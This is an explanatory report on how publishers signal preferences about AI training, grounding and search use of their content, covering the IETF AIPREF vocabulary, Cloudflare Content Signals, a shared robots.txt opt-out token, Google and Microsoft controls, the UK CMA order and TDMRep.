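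One participant in Toronto warned that a permissive search category could let search providers train broad AI models on publishers' content under the guise of providing search. The group responded with the condition that such models may serve only the search application.

Search companies and their allies argued that the vocabulary had to fit existing technology. At the March meeting, one participant said that all search now uses AI and that "classic" and "AI" search differ only in their output, according to the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026). The participant added that companies would not maintain an outdated search system for sites that refuse AI and would more likely leave those sites out of the index. The chairs came to accept that essentially all search uses AI.

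That prediction explains why some participants saw an imbalance of power. Few publishers can realistically refuse AI use if refusing removes them from search results. The override in version 08 lets a search engine follow `train-ai=n` and still rank the page and show ordinary links and excerpts. A search company can still leave out a site that disallows AI use, because the vocabulary cannot require anyone to index a page.

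The search companies also gained a looser rule on excerpts. The Zurich wording allowed only verbatim text, but 75% of those polled in Toronto favoured removing the word "verbatim", partly so that search engines could translate excerpts. Some participants asked how to tell an adapted excerpt from a summary without it. Version 08 relies on the excerpt's purpose of helping people judge relevance, and sets no maximum length. Versions 06 and 07 stated that existing limits on excerpt size would still apply, but Keller and Thomson left that sentence out of version 08.

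In a poll in Toronto, participants strongly preferred a broad definition of training that would cover AI models in general, but the group moved toward a narrower one. Some participants feared that a narrow definition would allow a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for a non-generative purpose and later uses it to generate text. Others did not want to cover spam filters or tools that detect child abuse images. Version 06 covered any model that can generate content. Keller and Thomson narrowed this in version 07 to models that someone uses to generate content, and version 08 adds models that someone makes available for that use. If a company changed a model's purpose to generating content, the definition would then cover the model, but the training would already have taken place.

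Open-access advocates object to the project more broadly. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access to public information is a central benefit of an open internet and that people need it to find, preserve and analyse what is online. A participant in Toronto made the related point that people who publish openly on the web have traditionally not controlled what readers do with the information.

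Their more practical concern is that cautious institutions will treat a preference as a prohibition. A university library might delete a collection or cancel a research project because of an `n` that the law allows it to disregard. In version 05, Keller and Thomson answered this concern with examples of people who might ignore a preference:

- someone producing captions or accessible formats for disabled readers
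- a cultural heritage organisation improving access to old web collections
- an educational institution building research tools
- a website looking for harmful material among its users' uploads

Some participants in Toronto wanted to keep such a list to reassure libraries and universities. Others replied that the IETF has no mandate to write exceptions to licences and that parts of the text relied on American legal ideas such as fair use. Version 06 reduced the examples to a general mention of the public interest, and version 07 removed that too. The current text leaves the decision to whoever receives the preference and adds only that preferences do not affect existing copyright exceptions. This gives librarians less help than the earlier list did.

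### Cloudflare's Content Signals

Cloudflare's vocabulary has the same three-part shape. Tremante and Romm (2025), in *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals*, submitted it to AIPREF in October 2025, and Open Future took its likeness to the Zurich proposal as a sign that the three categories match what website owners want to control. In a robots.txt file, the signal looks like this:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
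```

The definitions overlap with the IETF's but are not identical.

| Use | IETF vocabulary, version 08 | Content Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Training | `train-ai` covers generative models only | `ai-train` covers the training or fine-tuning of AI models in general |
| Input to a model | `ai-use` covers any input to a generative model that the user did not provide directly | `ai-input` covers retrieval, grounding and other real-time taking of content for AI search answers |
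| Search | `search` covers links and excerpts but not summaries, and includes training models for search | `search` covers links and excerpts but not summaries |

Content Signals cover more kinds of training than the IETF vocabulary does. A newspaper that sets `ai-train=no` refuses to let a company train a spam filter on its articles, a use that `train-ai=n` does not cover. Content Signals may cover less model input, since Cloudflare's definition focuses on live search answers. If a company has a generative model write staff briefings from articles it stored earlier, that is AI use under the IETF draft, but it is less clear that `ai-input` covers it.

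The ranking model is harder to classify. It is an AI model, so `ai-train=no` appears to forbid training it. But Tremante and Romm offer an alternative definition of search, copied from an earlier IETF draft, under which a preference about search applies to the search parts of an application regardless of the site's other preferences. Under that definition, `search=yes` would prevail, although the text does not mention training. The results for the other three uses are the same as under the IETF draft. The newspaper refuses the chatbot's training, allows the link with an excerpt, and has expressed no preference about the summary.

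A site owner cannot copy terms directly between Content Signals and the IETF vocabulary. Cloudflare's Content Signals uses the label `ai-train` with the values `yes` and `no`, while the IETF draft uses `train-ai` and accepts only `y` and `n`. Software that follows the IETF draft ignores labels it does not know, so a Content-Usage rule with `ai-train=no` would leave the preference on training unknown. In Toronto, a participant described the AI-input categories in Content Signals and in Really Simple Licensing, a format for licence terms, as designed to be compatible with AIPREF. Someone would still have to write a translation between the systems.

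The two systems also take different legal positions. AIPREF participants debated whether a site's terms of use should prevail over its signals and settled on neutral wording, under which preferences do not change the applicable law. When Cloudflare introduced Content Signals in September 2025, it supplied explanatory text for robots.txt that makes following the signals a condition of access to the site. The text also describes any restriction as an express reservation of rights under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, by which the publisher claims to withdraw its work from the EU's general exception for text and data mining.

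Cloudflare could also deploy its signals without waiting for a standard. By its own count in September 2025, it managed robots.txt files for more than 3.8 million domains, at their owners' request, and it announced that it would add `search=yes, ai-train=no` to those files. This count measures how many sites publish the signal, not how many owners chose its terms or how many AI companies follow it. Cloudflare left `ai-input` out of the default because it did not want to guess its customers' wishes, so the default disallows training but states no preference about AI answers.

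## The shared training opt-out announced in October 2026

By October 2026 the AIPREF working group had nearly settled its definition of AI training, but its members were still arguing over other uses such as grounding, as Cooper describes. On October 30 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic sent the group a ten-page draft that borrows the training definition and does not cover the other uses. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would follow it, and Kelley wrote to the group's mailing list that Anthropic had started work on supporting it.

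The draft gives site owners one name to put in robots.txt instead of a separate name for each developer. They can add it now, but it has no effect yet. None of the four companies had begun to apply it by November 6, according to *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026), a guide for companies that buy web data. Google's log of documentation changes, which runs to November 24, lists only a plan to support it.

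### Looking up a preference

Kelley illustrates the token with a site that refuses training on everything except its press kit:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

No crawler goes by this name. It is a policy token, and it addresses AI training by any company that takes part. Under it, Disallow expresses a preference against training and Allow expresses a preference in favour. A company that wants to train on a page looks up the preference as follows:

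1. It looks in the site's robots.txt for a group that names `__usage_ai-training`. If it finds none, the site has expressed no preference and the lookup ends.
2. Within the group, the longest matching rule decides, as it does for a crawler.

A photograph at /press-kit/mayor.jpg matches both rules. The longer rule takes precedence, so the site's stated preference is to allow training on the photograph. A page at /about matches only "/", so the stated preference is to disallow training on that page.

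An ordinary crawler that finds no group for itself falls back on the wildcard group, but a company looking up the training token must not. For example, the wildcard group in the regional newspaper's file disallows only /drafts/, to keep unfamiliar crawlers away from unfinished articles. If that group also applied to the token, the newspaper would appear to favour training on everything it has published.

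The same rule can disappoint site owners. Kessler points out that an owner who blocks every crawler with `User-agent: *` and `Disallow: /` has refused crawling but expressed no preference about training. Kelley told the mailing list that no robots.txt file published before his draft expresses a training preference. A rule against GPTBot or Google-Extended still applies to OpenAI or Google, but it does not count as a refusal to other companies.

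### Why existing software can read the token

A robots.txt parser typically checks whether a crawler with a given name may request a given path. A company can give the parser the token instead of a crawler's name and treat the result as the site's training preference. The company also has to check that the file contains a group for the token, because the parser falls back on the wildcard group if it doesn't.

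The working group's own method requires more new software. Illyes and Thomson put preferences in a new kind of line, Content-Usage, and Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's parser discards lines it does not recognise. Cooper regards the token's compatibility with existing crawlers as its main value.

The token also saves the newspaper from having to copy a Content-Usage rule into every group in its file, because a single group for the token applies to every participating company. Rijo writes that one of Kelley's goals for the draft is to let site owners express a preference without restating their existing rules.

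Software that does not support the token skips the group, as it would skip rules for an unrecognized crawler. Kelley added the double underscore because some parsers match names loosely and might match a plainer name to a crawler's. The robots.txt standard allows underscores and hyphens in names, so the token requires no change to it.

Because the opt-out reuses the old syntax, "Disallow" has two meanings. Under GPTBot, it means the crawler should not request a page, while under the token it restricts only what a company does with the page afterwards. A training crawler can comply with the token and still download the whole site, so a newspaper that wants to reduce its server load still needs a rule for each crawler or a network block.

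### What each company has promised

The four companies will read the same line, but a refusal will cover different uses at each.

| Company | What a refusal will cover | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Training of Gemini models, plus grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, unless the site has its own rule for Google-Extended | Early 2027 |
| Microsoft | Training; grounding has a separate setting | February 1, 2027 |
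| OpenAI | "foundational generative AI training" | "in the coming months" |
| Anthropic | AI training as the draft defines it | No date |

John Mueller, who speaks for Google Search to website owners, explained Google's plan in a post that Schwartz (2026) quotes in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. If a site refuses training with the token and has no rule for Google-Extended, Google will treat Google-Extended as disallowed. Google-Extended covers grounding as well as training, so a site that meant to refuse only training will also drop out of grounded answers in the Gemini app. If the site does have a rule for Google-Extended, Google will follow that rule because it is more specific.

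| Rule for the shared token | Rule for Google-Extended | Gemini training | Gemini grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disallow | None | Refused | Refused |
| Disallow | Allow | Allowed | Allowed |
| None or Allow | Disallow | Refused | Refused |

No combination of rules lets a publisher refuse Gemini training and keep grounding. Mueller presents the separate rule as a way for sites to "pick and choose", and he says sites that explicitly allow Google-Extended can receive clicks from the Gemini app. But a publisher who adds that rule to get the clicks also permits Gemini training, which the shared token was supposed to prevent. Kessler expects that Gemini may have fewer pages to cite in 2027, for reasons the publishers did not intend.

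The newspaper already disallows Google-Extended on everything except its press releases, so adding the token would change nothing for it at Google.

**Microsoft.** Microsoft separates the two uses. It will read the shared token as a preference about training, and it is adding a grounding preference that a site sets page by page, in a tag on the page or in an HTTP header. The grounding preference has three possible settings:

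- By default, Microsoft may use the page for grounding.
- A site can refuse grounding altogether.
- A site can choose `DisallowExtended`, which lets Microsoft use the page in its own products, such as Copilot and Bing's AI Mode, but not in Web IQ, the grounding services it sells to other businesses.

If the newspaper adds the shared token and leaves grounding at the default, Microsoft is allowed to cite the flood-barrier article in Copilot but not to train on it. Neither preference affects a page's listing in ordinary Bing results, but a site that refuses grounding will appear less often in AI answers.

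Microsoft will also accept a training preference for a single page, and that preference will override robots.txt. An editor could use it to allow training on one article from a site that otherwise refuses it. The header in Illyes and Thomson's draft can only add restrictions to a site-wide refusal, so it could not make that exception.

**The end of NoArchive and NoCache as AI signals.** Some sites already use two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to control how Microsoft uses their content for AI. In 2023, Microsoft's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* gave these tags a second meaning for Bing Chat, the predecessor of Copilot. If a page had neither tag, Microsoft could use it in chat answers and in training. NoCache limited both uses and NoArchive ruled both out, so a publisher could not refuse only training.

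The new preferences will replace these tags in stages. The dates below come from Microsoft's announcement, as reported by Sasson and by Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2026 | Sites that still use NoArchive or NoCache on that day can record a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools |
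| February 1, 2027 | Microsoft starts to honour the new preferences as it crawls |
| March 1, 2027 | NoArchive and NoCache stop counting as training or grounding signals |
| September 30, 2027 | The temporary grounding preferences expire |

Press accounts disagree about when the old tags end. Sasson, Rijo and Kessler all give March 1. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives February 1, but that is the day Microsoft starts reading the new preferences.

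A site can lose the old protection before March, however. Once Microsoft detects either new preference anywhere on a site, it will disregard every NoArchive and NoCache tag there. The shared token is one of these preferences, so a publisher who adds it mainly to refuse training at OpenAI could open its NoArchive pages to grounding in Copilot, because grounding is allowed by default. To avoid this, the publisher would have to put the new grounding preference on those pages first or record the temporary one. Removing the old tags before December 15 would make the site ineligible for the temporary preference.

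In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the commitment voluntary and promises a further update on how it will apply the signal. Those details matter because OpenAI refers to "foundational" training, while the definition that Kelley borrows also covers fine-tuning. OpenAI may intend the same scope, but its wording could also mean a narrower one.

OpenAI will keep its existing crawler controls. It has not explained what it will do if a site refuses training with the token but allows GPTBot by name. In the equivalent case, Google has said that its own token takes precedence. Until OpenAI clarifies this, Sasson advises site owners to keep the two rules consistent.

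Anthropic employs the draft's author but has made the least formal commitment. Rijo quotes Kelley's message to the mailing list, which says the company "has already started implementing support for this draft" but gives no date. Kelley also warned that support across all of Anthropic's services would take time. Cooper writes that all four companies have committed to deploying the token by 2027, which is firmer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's own wording.

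Meta has not committed to the token. According to Abu-Fadel, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said on X that the company firmly backs letting publishers state how others may use their work. In October, Sasson's publication, Technical SEO News, reported that new Meta terms give the company the right to crawl the sites of businesses that use its products and to train AI on them. To refuse Meta's training crawler, a newspaper still has to name Meta-ExternalAgent in its robots.txt.

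### Is one line enough?

The main argument for the token is that it saves work. Cooper sees it as one simple replacement for a growing list of crawler names. Kessler expects more sites to refuse training once doing so takes less effort.

For now, the token would shorten the newspaper's file only modestly. The file lists seven names to refuse training. Once all four companies support the token, it could replace three of them (GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Google-Extended) and would also refuse training to Microsoft, which the file does not cover. The newspaper would still need separate lines for Applebot-Extended, Meta-ExternalAgent, CCBot and Bytespider, whose operators are not among the four backers. It would also have to keep the lines for GPTBot and ClaudeBot if it wanted those crawlers to stop visiting. The list would shrink much further if most other developers joined, as OpenAI has urged.

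Critics object first that the token has no way to express permissions for real-time retrieval or search. Cooper argues that the dispute between publishers and AI companies has shifted from training to inference, where a model uses a page to answer a question. Some licensing agreements now cover real-time retrieval. Cooper also thinks a simple way to declare "search: yes; AI training: no" could have been powerful with Google and Microsoft behind it.

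Google replies that sites can benefit from the training definition while the working group continues to discuss the rest of the vocabulary. This argument is reasonable for grounding, where the group remains divided, but weaker for search, because Cooper reports that the group had provisionally agreed on most of the search definition too. Microsoft's grounding preference also shows that a company can offer a separate control without waiting for the IETF, although that preference applies only to Microsoft.

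The way the companies introduced the token has also drawn criticism. Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, told the trade publication Digiday that backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process. The companies announced their support on the day Kelley submitted the draft, before the working group could discuss it. Anyone can submit such a draft, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. The group had already adopted two other drafts, the vocabulary and Content-Usage. Cooper describes OpenAI's contributions to the group's work as minimal.

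In the companies' defence, robots.txt was in use for 28 years before the IETF published a standard for it, and the working group had missed two of its deadlines. Google says it will keep refining the proposal through the group, which could adopt the token or fold it into the Content-Usage draft. But Cooper points out that if site owners edit their files to suit the four largest providers, the token could become the de facto standard whatever the IETF decides. Kelley's draft will expire on May 3, 2027, unless he replaces it, but companies would not have to drop support if it did.

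Springer also objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out. This overstates what the draft does, since a missing group expresses no preference either way, but he is largely right in practice. A site with no relevant rules remains open to Gemini training, and GPTBot may crawl any site that does not disallow it. A different file format would not change this, because each company chooses how to treat sites that express no preference, unless the law requires a particular treatment.

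Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, an advertising company that works with independent publishers, called the token "window dressing". He objects that the four companies have not promised to stop buying pages from third-party scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl. The token could in principle cover those pages, because it applies to the use of content rather than to a particular crawler. A company that bought a copy of the flood-barrier article could check the article's original address against the newspaper's robots.txt before training on it, but none of the four has promised to do this. Bannister still sees some value in the token as "one other arrow" among the many controls publishers already have to manage.

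## Search engines that use one crawler for search and AI

Googlebot collects pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as for ordinary search results, so a newspaper that disallows it to stay out of the AI answers also loses its search listings. The European Publishers Council told the British competition regulator that publishers cannot give up those listings and therefore have to allow Googlebot on terms that Google alone sets.

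### What snippet controls could do

Until June 2026, the closest thing to a separate control was `nosnippet`, a tag publishers use to tell Google not to show an excerpt from a page. It keeps the page's text out of AI Overviews, but it also removes the excerpt under the ordinary search result, as the trade publication Search Engine Journal points out. With this tag, the flood-barrier article would appear in Google's results as only a headline and a link.

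A related attribute, `data-nosnippet`, covers only a marked passage. The newspaper could use it to withhold the barrier's opening date from AI answers, but Google would then also omit the date from the ordinary excerpt. The table compares these controls with the generative AI control that Google introduced in June 2026.

| Control | Link in ordinary results | Excerpt under the link | AI answers in Google Search |
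|---|---|---|---|
| `noindex` | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| `nosnippet` | Kept | Removed | Page withheld |
| `data-nosnippet` on one passage | Kept | Kept, without the passage | Passage withheld |
| Google-Extended disallowed | Kept | Kept | Unaffected |
| Search generative AI control set to exclude | Kept | Kept | Page withheld |

### The British order

In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search. The CMA gives this status to companies with substantial and entrenched market power, whether or not they have broken the law, and can then set rules for their conduct. On June 3, 2026, it imposed its first such rule, the publisher conduct requirement.

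The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, which contains the binding text, applies to pages that Google collects with Googlebot or any other crawler that serves general search. Anyone who makes content available on the web counts as a publisher, even outside Britain, but the duties concern AI output shown to people in the UK. A French newspaper can therefore withhold its articles from AI answers that British readers see, but the order does not require Google to keep those articles out of AI answers for readers in France.

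Google must let publishers withhold their pages from both training and grounding, in Google Search and in its other generative AI services, such as the Gemini app and Vertex AI. In its *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes*, the CMA says it expects Google-Extended to cover training for all these services and grounding outside Search. Grounding inside Search needs a separate control, which publishers must be able to apply to a directory or a single page.

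The CMA counts fine-tuning as training. Its first proposal left out fine-tuning of the search models, and publishers objected that Google could fine-tune on pages they had withdrawn from grounding. Google replied that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost traffic and that the same models might help rank pages, so leaving content out might make ranking worse. In *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the order, the CMA decided that Google could limit this risk.

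Google later confirmed that it could keep withheld pages out of fine-tuning for models "exclusively used" to generate AI answers in Search. The order omits the word "exclusively" and covers the models used to generate those answers. A model that both ranks pages and writes answers therefore appears to fall under the order but outside Google's assurance.

A refusal of training applies only to future training. Google does not have to remove a page from a model that already contains it.

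Google also may not obtain withheld pages in other ways, such as knowingly paying a third party to crawl the site. The CMA makes an exception for open-source datasets whose makers obtained the content legally. Publishers including the Financial Times and the Daily Mail's owner, DMG Media, warned that this could let Google ignore their refusals, and that the legality of some datasets is disputed. The CMA answered that its order concerns content from Google's own crawling and that anyone can use an open dataset. A copy of the flood-barrier article in a public web archive could therefore still reach Google's training data after the newspaper refuses.

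### Protection for sites that opt out

Google must not penalise a publisher for using the controls, for example by ranking its pages lower. It also must not change how it displays those pages in order to reduce clicks, and the CMA says that a site that opts out should keep its ordinary snippets. The CMA added a general ban on penalties, which is not limited to results shown in the UK, because publishers might fear that Google would retaliate in other countries.

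The CMA considers Google's purpose when judging whether Google has penalised a site. It accepts that Google may be unable to control every indirect effect of an opt-out on ranking, so a newspaper's fall in the results after opting out would not prove a breach. Google may also promote the benefits of its AI features, or negotiate an agreement with a publisher about using the controls.

The order took effect in stages:

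| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| June 3, 2026 | The CMA imposes the order and asks for Google's implementation plan within a month |
| December 3, 2026 | All duties take effect except page-level control |
| January 3, 2027 | First compliance report |
| March 3, 2027 | Page-level control over grounding in Search |
| July 3, 2027 | Second compliance report |
| July 3, 2028 | Third compliance report, with further reports each year |
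| October 10, 2030 | The order ends, unless the CMA changes or revokes it earlier |

The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires Google to include in each report data on how many publishers use each control, and to explain how it tested that the controls work, how it avoided acquiring withheld pages from elsewhere, and how it handled complaints. The CMA expects to require Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version of each report.

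Several publishers wanted an independent audit at the start. Google called this inefficient and disproportionate. The CMA did not require an audit, although it can commission an outside expert later. Publishers therefore depend on Google's account of its systems and on the CMA's ability to check it.

### How finely should publishers be able to choose?

Many publishers, including the BBC and the Guardian's owner, asked for separate controls over training, fine-tuning and grounding. They said these uses have different purposes and that they could bargain better if they could withhold one without the others. Google objected that separate controls outside Search would allow "free-riding", because a publisher could accept grounding to keep its traffic while refusing the training that makes the AI products possible.

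The CMA did not order the split. It thought additional controls within Search could work but might become too complicated for publishers to use well. Its main concern outside Search was that Google could use its position in search to gain an advantage over other AI companies, and it saw no evidence that dividing Google-Extended was necessary to prevent that.

Several publishers also wanted to accept or refuse AI Overviews and AI Mode separately. They argued that people use the two differently, and that publishers who felt obliged to appear in AI Overviews because of their prominence would otherwise have to accept AI Mode too. Google described Search as an integrated product in which users increasingly move between the two. The CMA again found no evidence that separate choices were necessary, so publishers must accept or refuse both.

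The CMA sided with publishers on page-level control. Google had argued that such control would require repeated recrawling, which would raise costs for itself and publishers, and would make its service inconsistent for users. The CMA had seen no evidence of extra crawling and noted that Google already offers comparable choices for individual pages. A site-wide control is of little use to the many sites that could withdraw only some of their content without serious harm.

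Google also worried that the industry would adopt a different standard after it had built a page-level control. The CMA gave Google nine months instead of six and promised to reconsider this part of the order if an alternative standard emerges. A finished IETF vocabulary with a category for AI use might be such a standard.

### Should Google run separate crawlers?

Cloudflare, the BBC, the News Media Alliance and other respondents preferred that Google use separate crawlers for search and generative AI. A newspaper could then disallow the AI crawler in robots.txt or block it at the server, and its logs would show how often each crawler visited. Supporters said Google's controls would not give them the same data or the same confidence that Google was following their choices. Some also thought separate crawlers would work better with outside tools and content marketplaces. Cloudflare, which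 sells tools for managing crawlers, considered Google's controls the more complex option.

Google called crawler separation an extreme structural remedy that would disrupt search and bring consumers no tangible benefit. Microsoft also told the CMA that separation would be disproportionate.

The CMA judged the two remedies comparably effective and chose the controls because it expected them to cost less. Both sides argued about those costs:

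- Two publishers said a second crawler would not add much load to their servers. The CMA replied that small costs per publisher become large across all the sites in Google's index.
- Critics of Google's cost estimates noted that it already runs several crawlers. The CMA replied that those crawlers are far smaller. It cited figures for May 2025 in which Googlebot made about half of all web crawls, Googlebot-Image 3.3% and Google's other crawlers 4.3%.

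The CMA used Google's own estimates, alongside other evidence, to judge the broad size of the costs. Its argument about cost is therefore plausible, but it relies partly on figures from Google, which opposed the remedy.

Its argument about enforcement is stronger. Even with separate crawlers, Google's search crawler would still download the flood-barrier article, and Google could pass that copy to an AI system internally. The newspaper could check its logs to confirm that the AI crawler had stayed away, but not to find out what happened to the search copy. The CMA would therefore have to examine Google's systems under either remedy. Without separate crawlers, publishers lost a clearer record of the AI crawling they do allow and a way to express refusal in robots.txt.

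Some respondents doubted that publishers could realistically use any opt-out, because AI Overviews have become so prominent. Google says AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than a billion. The CMA expects the order to strengthen publishers' bargaining position but has not required Google to pay them. In July 2026 the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a House of Lords committee that the regulator was ready to consider further measures, including work on payment for content.

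### Google's control in Search Console

Google offers its opt-out from AI answers as a setting in Search Console, its service for site owners. The control took effect on June 17, 2026, at first only for UK sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls*. Google extended it to all websites on August 31, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*. Publishers outside the UK can therefore use it even for readers the CMA's order does not cover.

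Google includes sites in its AI features by default. If an owner excludes a site, Google stops using its pages to ground AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's personalised feed, and stops linking to the site in those features. An owner cannot keep the links while refusing the grounding. Most content disappears from the features within one or two days, but some takes longer, according to *Search generative AI control*, Google's help page for the setting.

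The setting does not cover training. For that, Google directs owners to Google-Extended, which now also limits the training of the models behind AI answers in Search. The two controls combine as follows:

| Google-Extended | Search Console control | Grounding in Search | Training of Search's AI answer models | Gemini training and grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Include | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
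| Disallowed | Include | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Allowed | Exclude | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disallowed | Exclude | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The second row applies to all of the newspaper's content except its press releases. Within Google Search, that combination comes close to permission to cite without permission to train, but the newspaper's content no longer appears in grounded answers in the Gemini app.

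A site's reporting can still appear in AI answers after the site is excluded. Google warns that material from other sites will remain available and may look similar. If another news site republishes the flood-barrier article and leaves the setting at "include", Google can ground an answer on that copy.

The setting is stored in the site owner's Search Console account rather than in a public file like robots.txt, so other AI companies cannot read it, and a web archive that copies the page cannot record it.

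### Parent and child settings

Search Console divides websites into properties, and each property can have its own opt-out setting. A domain property such as example.com covers the whole domain, including its subdomains. A URL-prefix property such as https://www.example.com/press/ covers only addresses that begin that way. By default, each property inherits its setting from the closest parent whose owner has set one.

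To keep its articles out of AI answers but leave its press releases in, the newspaper can set its domain property to exclude, then add a property for the press directory and set that to include. Pages under that directory then follow the press setting. The newspaper's archive, on a separate subdomain, inherits the domain's exclusion, whereas robots.txt would require another file there.

The result would be different if the newspaper had set the exclusion only on https://www.example.com/. That property does not cover the archive's subdomain, the same site's address without "www", or addresses that begin with http instead of https.

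The manager of a child property can override the parent's choice. In October 2026, Google said that owners of the top-level domain would see a notification when this happens (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*). Without the notification, the manager of one section at a large publisher could reopen its pages to AI answers, and the head office might not notice.

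### Deciding without click data

A site owner deciding whether to opt out can use a report in Search Console to see which pages appeared in AI features and how often. The report breaks the figures down by country, device and date, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). At its worldwide release, it showed neither clicks nor the queries that led to an appearance. If the flood-barrier article had 10,000 impressions, the newspaper could not tell from the report whether 20 readers or 500 had followed the link. Southern (2026), in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, criticised Google for launching the control without the click data that owners need to decide whether to use it.

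The CMA expects Google to report clicks and click-through rates for its AI features separately from ordinary search. It also wants publishers to be able to identify visits that came from an AI answer, so they can check in their own analytics whether those readers stayed or subscribed. This duty covers UK users and began on December 3. A month earlier, Google had nothing to announce about adding more AI search data, according to *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026).

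Even with click counts, the newspaper would not know how many people would have visited from an ordinary result without an AI answer above it. Publishers asked for data to make this comparison, and many also wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google argued that figures for each feature would be volatile and misleading because users move between the two. The CMA kept to combined figures, which it considers sufficient for an informed choice.

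### Proceedings in the European Union

The European Commission is investigating the same practice under competition law. It opened the case in 2025 over concerns that publishers could not keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). The case also covers Google's use of YouTube creators' videos for AI training.

Google's new control could address part of the complaint. The Commission has sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether it does, with answers due by August 28, 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*.

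French publishers are pursuing Google through both France's national competition authority and the European Commission. In August, a press association asked the French authority to make Google pay for using publishers' work in AI Overviews, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*. An opt-out alone would not meet that demand. At the end of October, five publisher groups complained to the Commission and submitted evidence from the French launch of AI Overviews on July 22. The Commission, whose investigation was still open then, can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*.

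## Permissions attached to files, works and registries

Suppose a local blog copies the freelance photographer's picture of the flood barrier from the newspaper's article. A crawler that finds the copy follows the blog's robots.txt, which may allow every use, so the newspaper's refusal of training has no effect there.

The newspaper's rules may not express the photographer's wishes. IPTC and PLUS (2025) told the British government that many pictures on news sites belong to wire services, agencies or individual photographers, who license them for limited uses. IPTC sets technical standards for news media, and PLUS sets standards for describing image licences. Academic publishers have a similar problem when readers download articles and store them on other sites. CHORUS (2025), a non-profit organisation that works on access to research, calls for "self-protecting" content in its slides. A signal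 inside a file may reach whoever receives a copy, although no signal can make the file protect itself.

### The TDM Reservation Protocol

A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, designed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) so that publishers could reserve their rights over text and data mining. According to W3C (2021), the group settled on three places for the statement, to suit different situations and technical skills:

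- a file on the server, at /.well-known/tdmrep.json, with rules for different paths
- an HTTP header for a page or file
- a tag in the HTML of a single page

In all three, `tdm-reservation` has the value 1 if the publisher reserves its rights and 0 if it does not. The publisher can add `tdm-policy`, a link to its terms. The newspaper's file might look like this:

```
[
  {
    "location": "/photos/",
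    "tdm-reservation": 1,
    "tdm-policy": "https://example.com/tdm-policy.json"
  },
  {
    "location": "/press/",
    "tdm-reservation": 0
  }
]
```

A developer who wants to mine /photos/flood-barrier.jpg finds the first rule, which reserves the newspaper's rights, and can follow the link to see whether the newspaper offers a licence. To reserve rights over one article, the newspaper would put `<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">` in that article's page.

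TDMRep's reservation value cannot separate retrieval from training. In *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, Keller (2026) compared the main vocabularies and found that only TDMRep lacks a category for AI training. Its designers wrote it before generative AI became common and wanted it to cover everything in the EU's general exception for text and data mining. A newspaper that sets the value to 1 therefore reserves its rights over AI training and every other kind of mining the exception covers.

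A publisher can state narrower terms in the linked policy. IPTC (2023) compared TDMRep with its own draft vocabulary and concluded that expressing "allowed, except for AI training" requires a reservation value of 1 plus a policy. A developer who reads only the value would see a general reservation and miss the permission for other uses.

Bitkom, a German digital industry association, criticises both parts of this design in *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), its response to an EU consultation on which protocols AI developers should honour. It argues that a blanket reservation can conflict with a more detailed robots.txt, and that links to outside policies can break. The newspaper's files could conflict in this way, since its robots.txt lets OAI-SearchBot access the photographs while its TDMRep file reserves all mining rights over them.

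The blog also doesn't copy the file, header or page tag when it copies the picture. IPTC's recommendations include embedding opt-outs in PDF files and e-books. These opt-outs stay with a downloaded copy, but a photograph needs a different method.

### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records of a file's origin and editing history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the technical standard. The record for a file is called a manifest, and each statement in it is an assertion. For the flood-barrier photograph, the process works as follows:

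1. The photographer's camera or editing software computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if the picture's data changes.
2. The software puts the hash in a manifest, along with assertions about matters such as the camera, the edits and the permitted uses.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and embeds it in the file.
4. A recipient's software checks the signature and computes the hash again. If either check fails, someone has altered the picture or the manifest since the photographer signed it.

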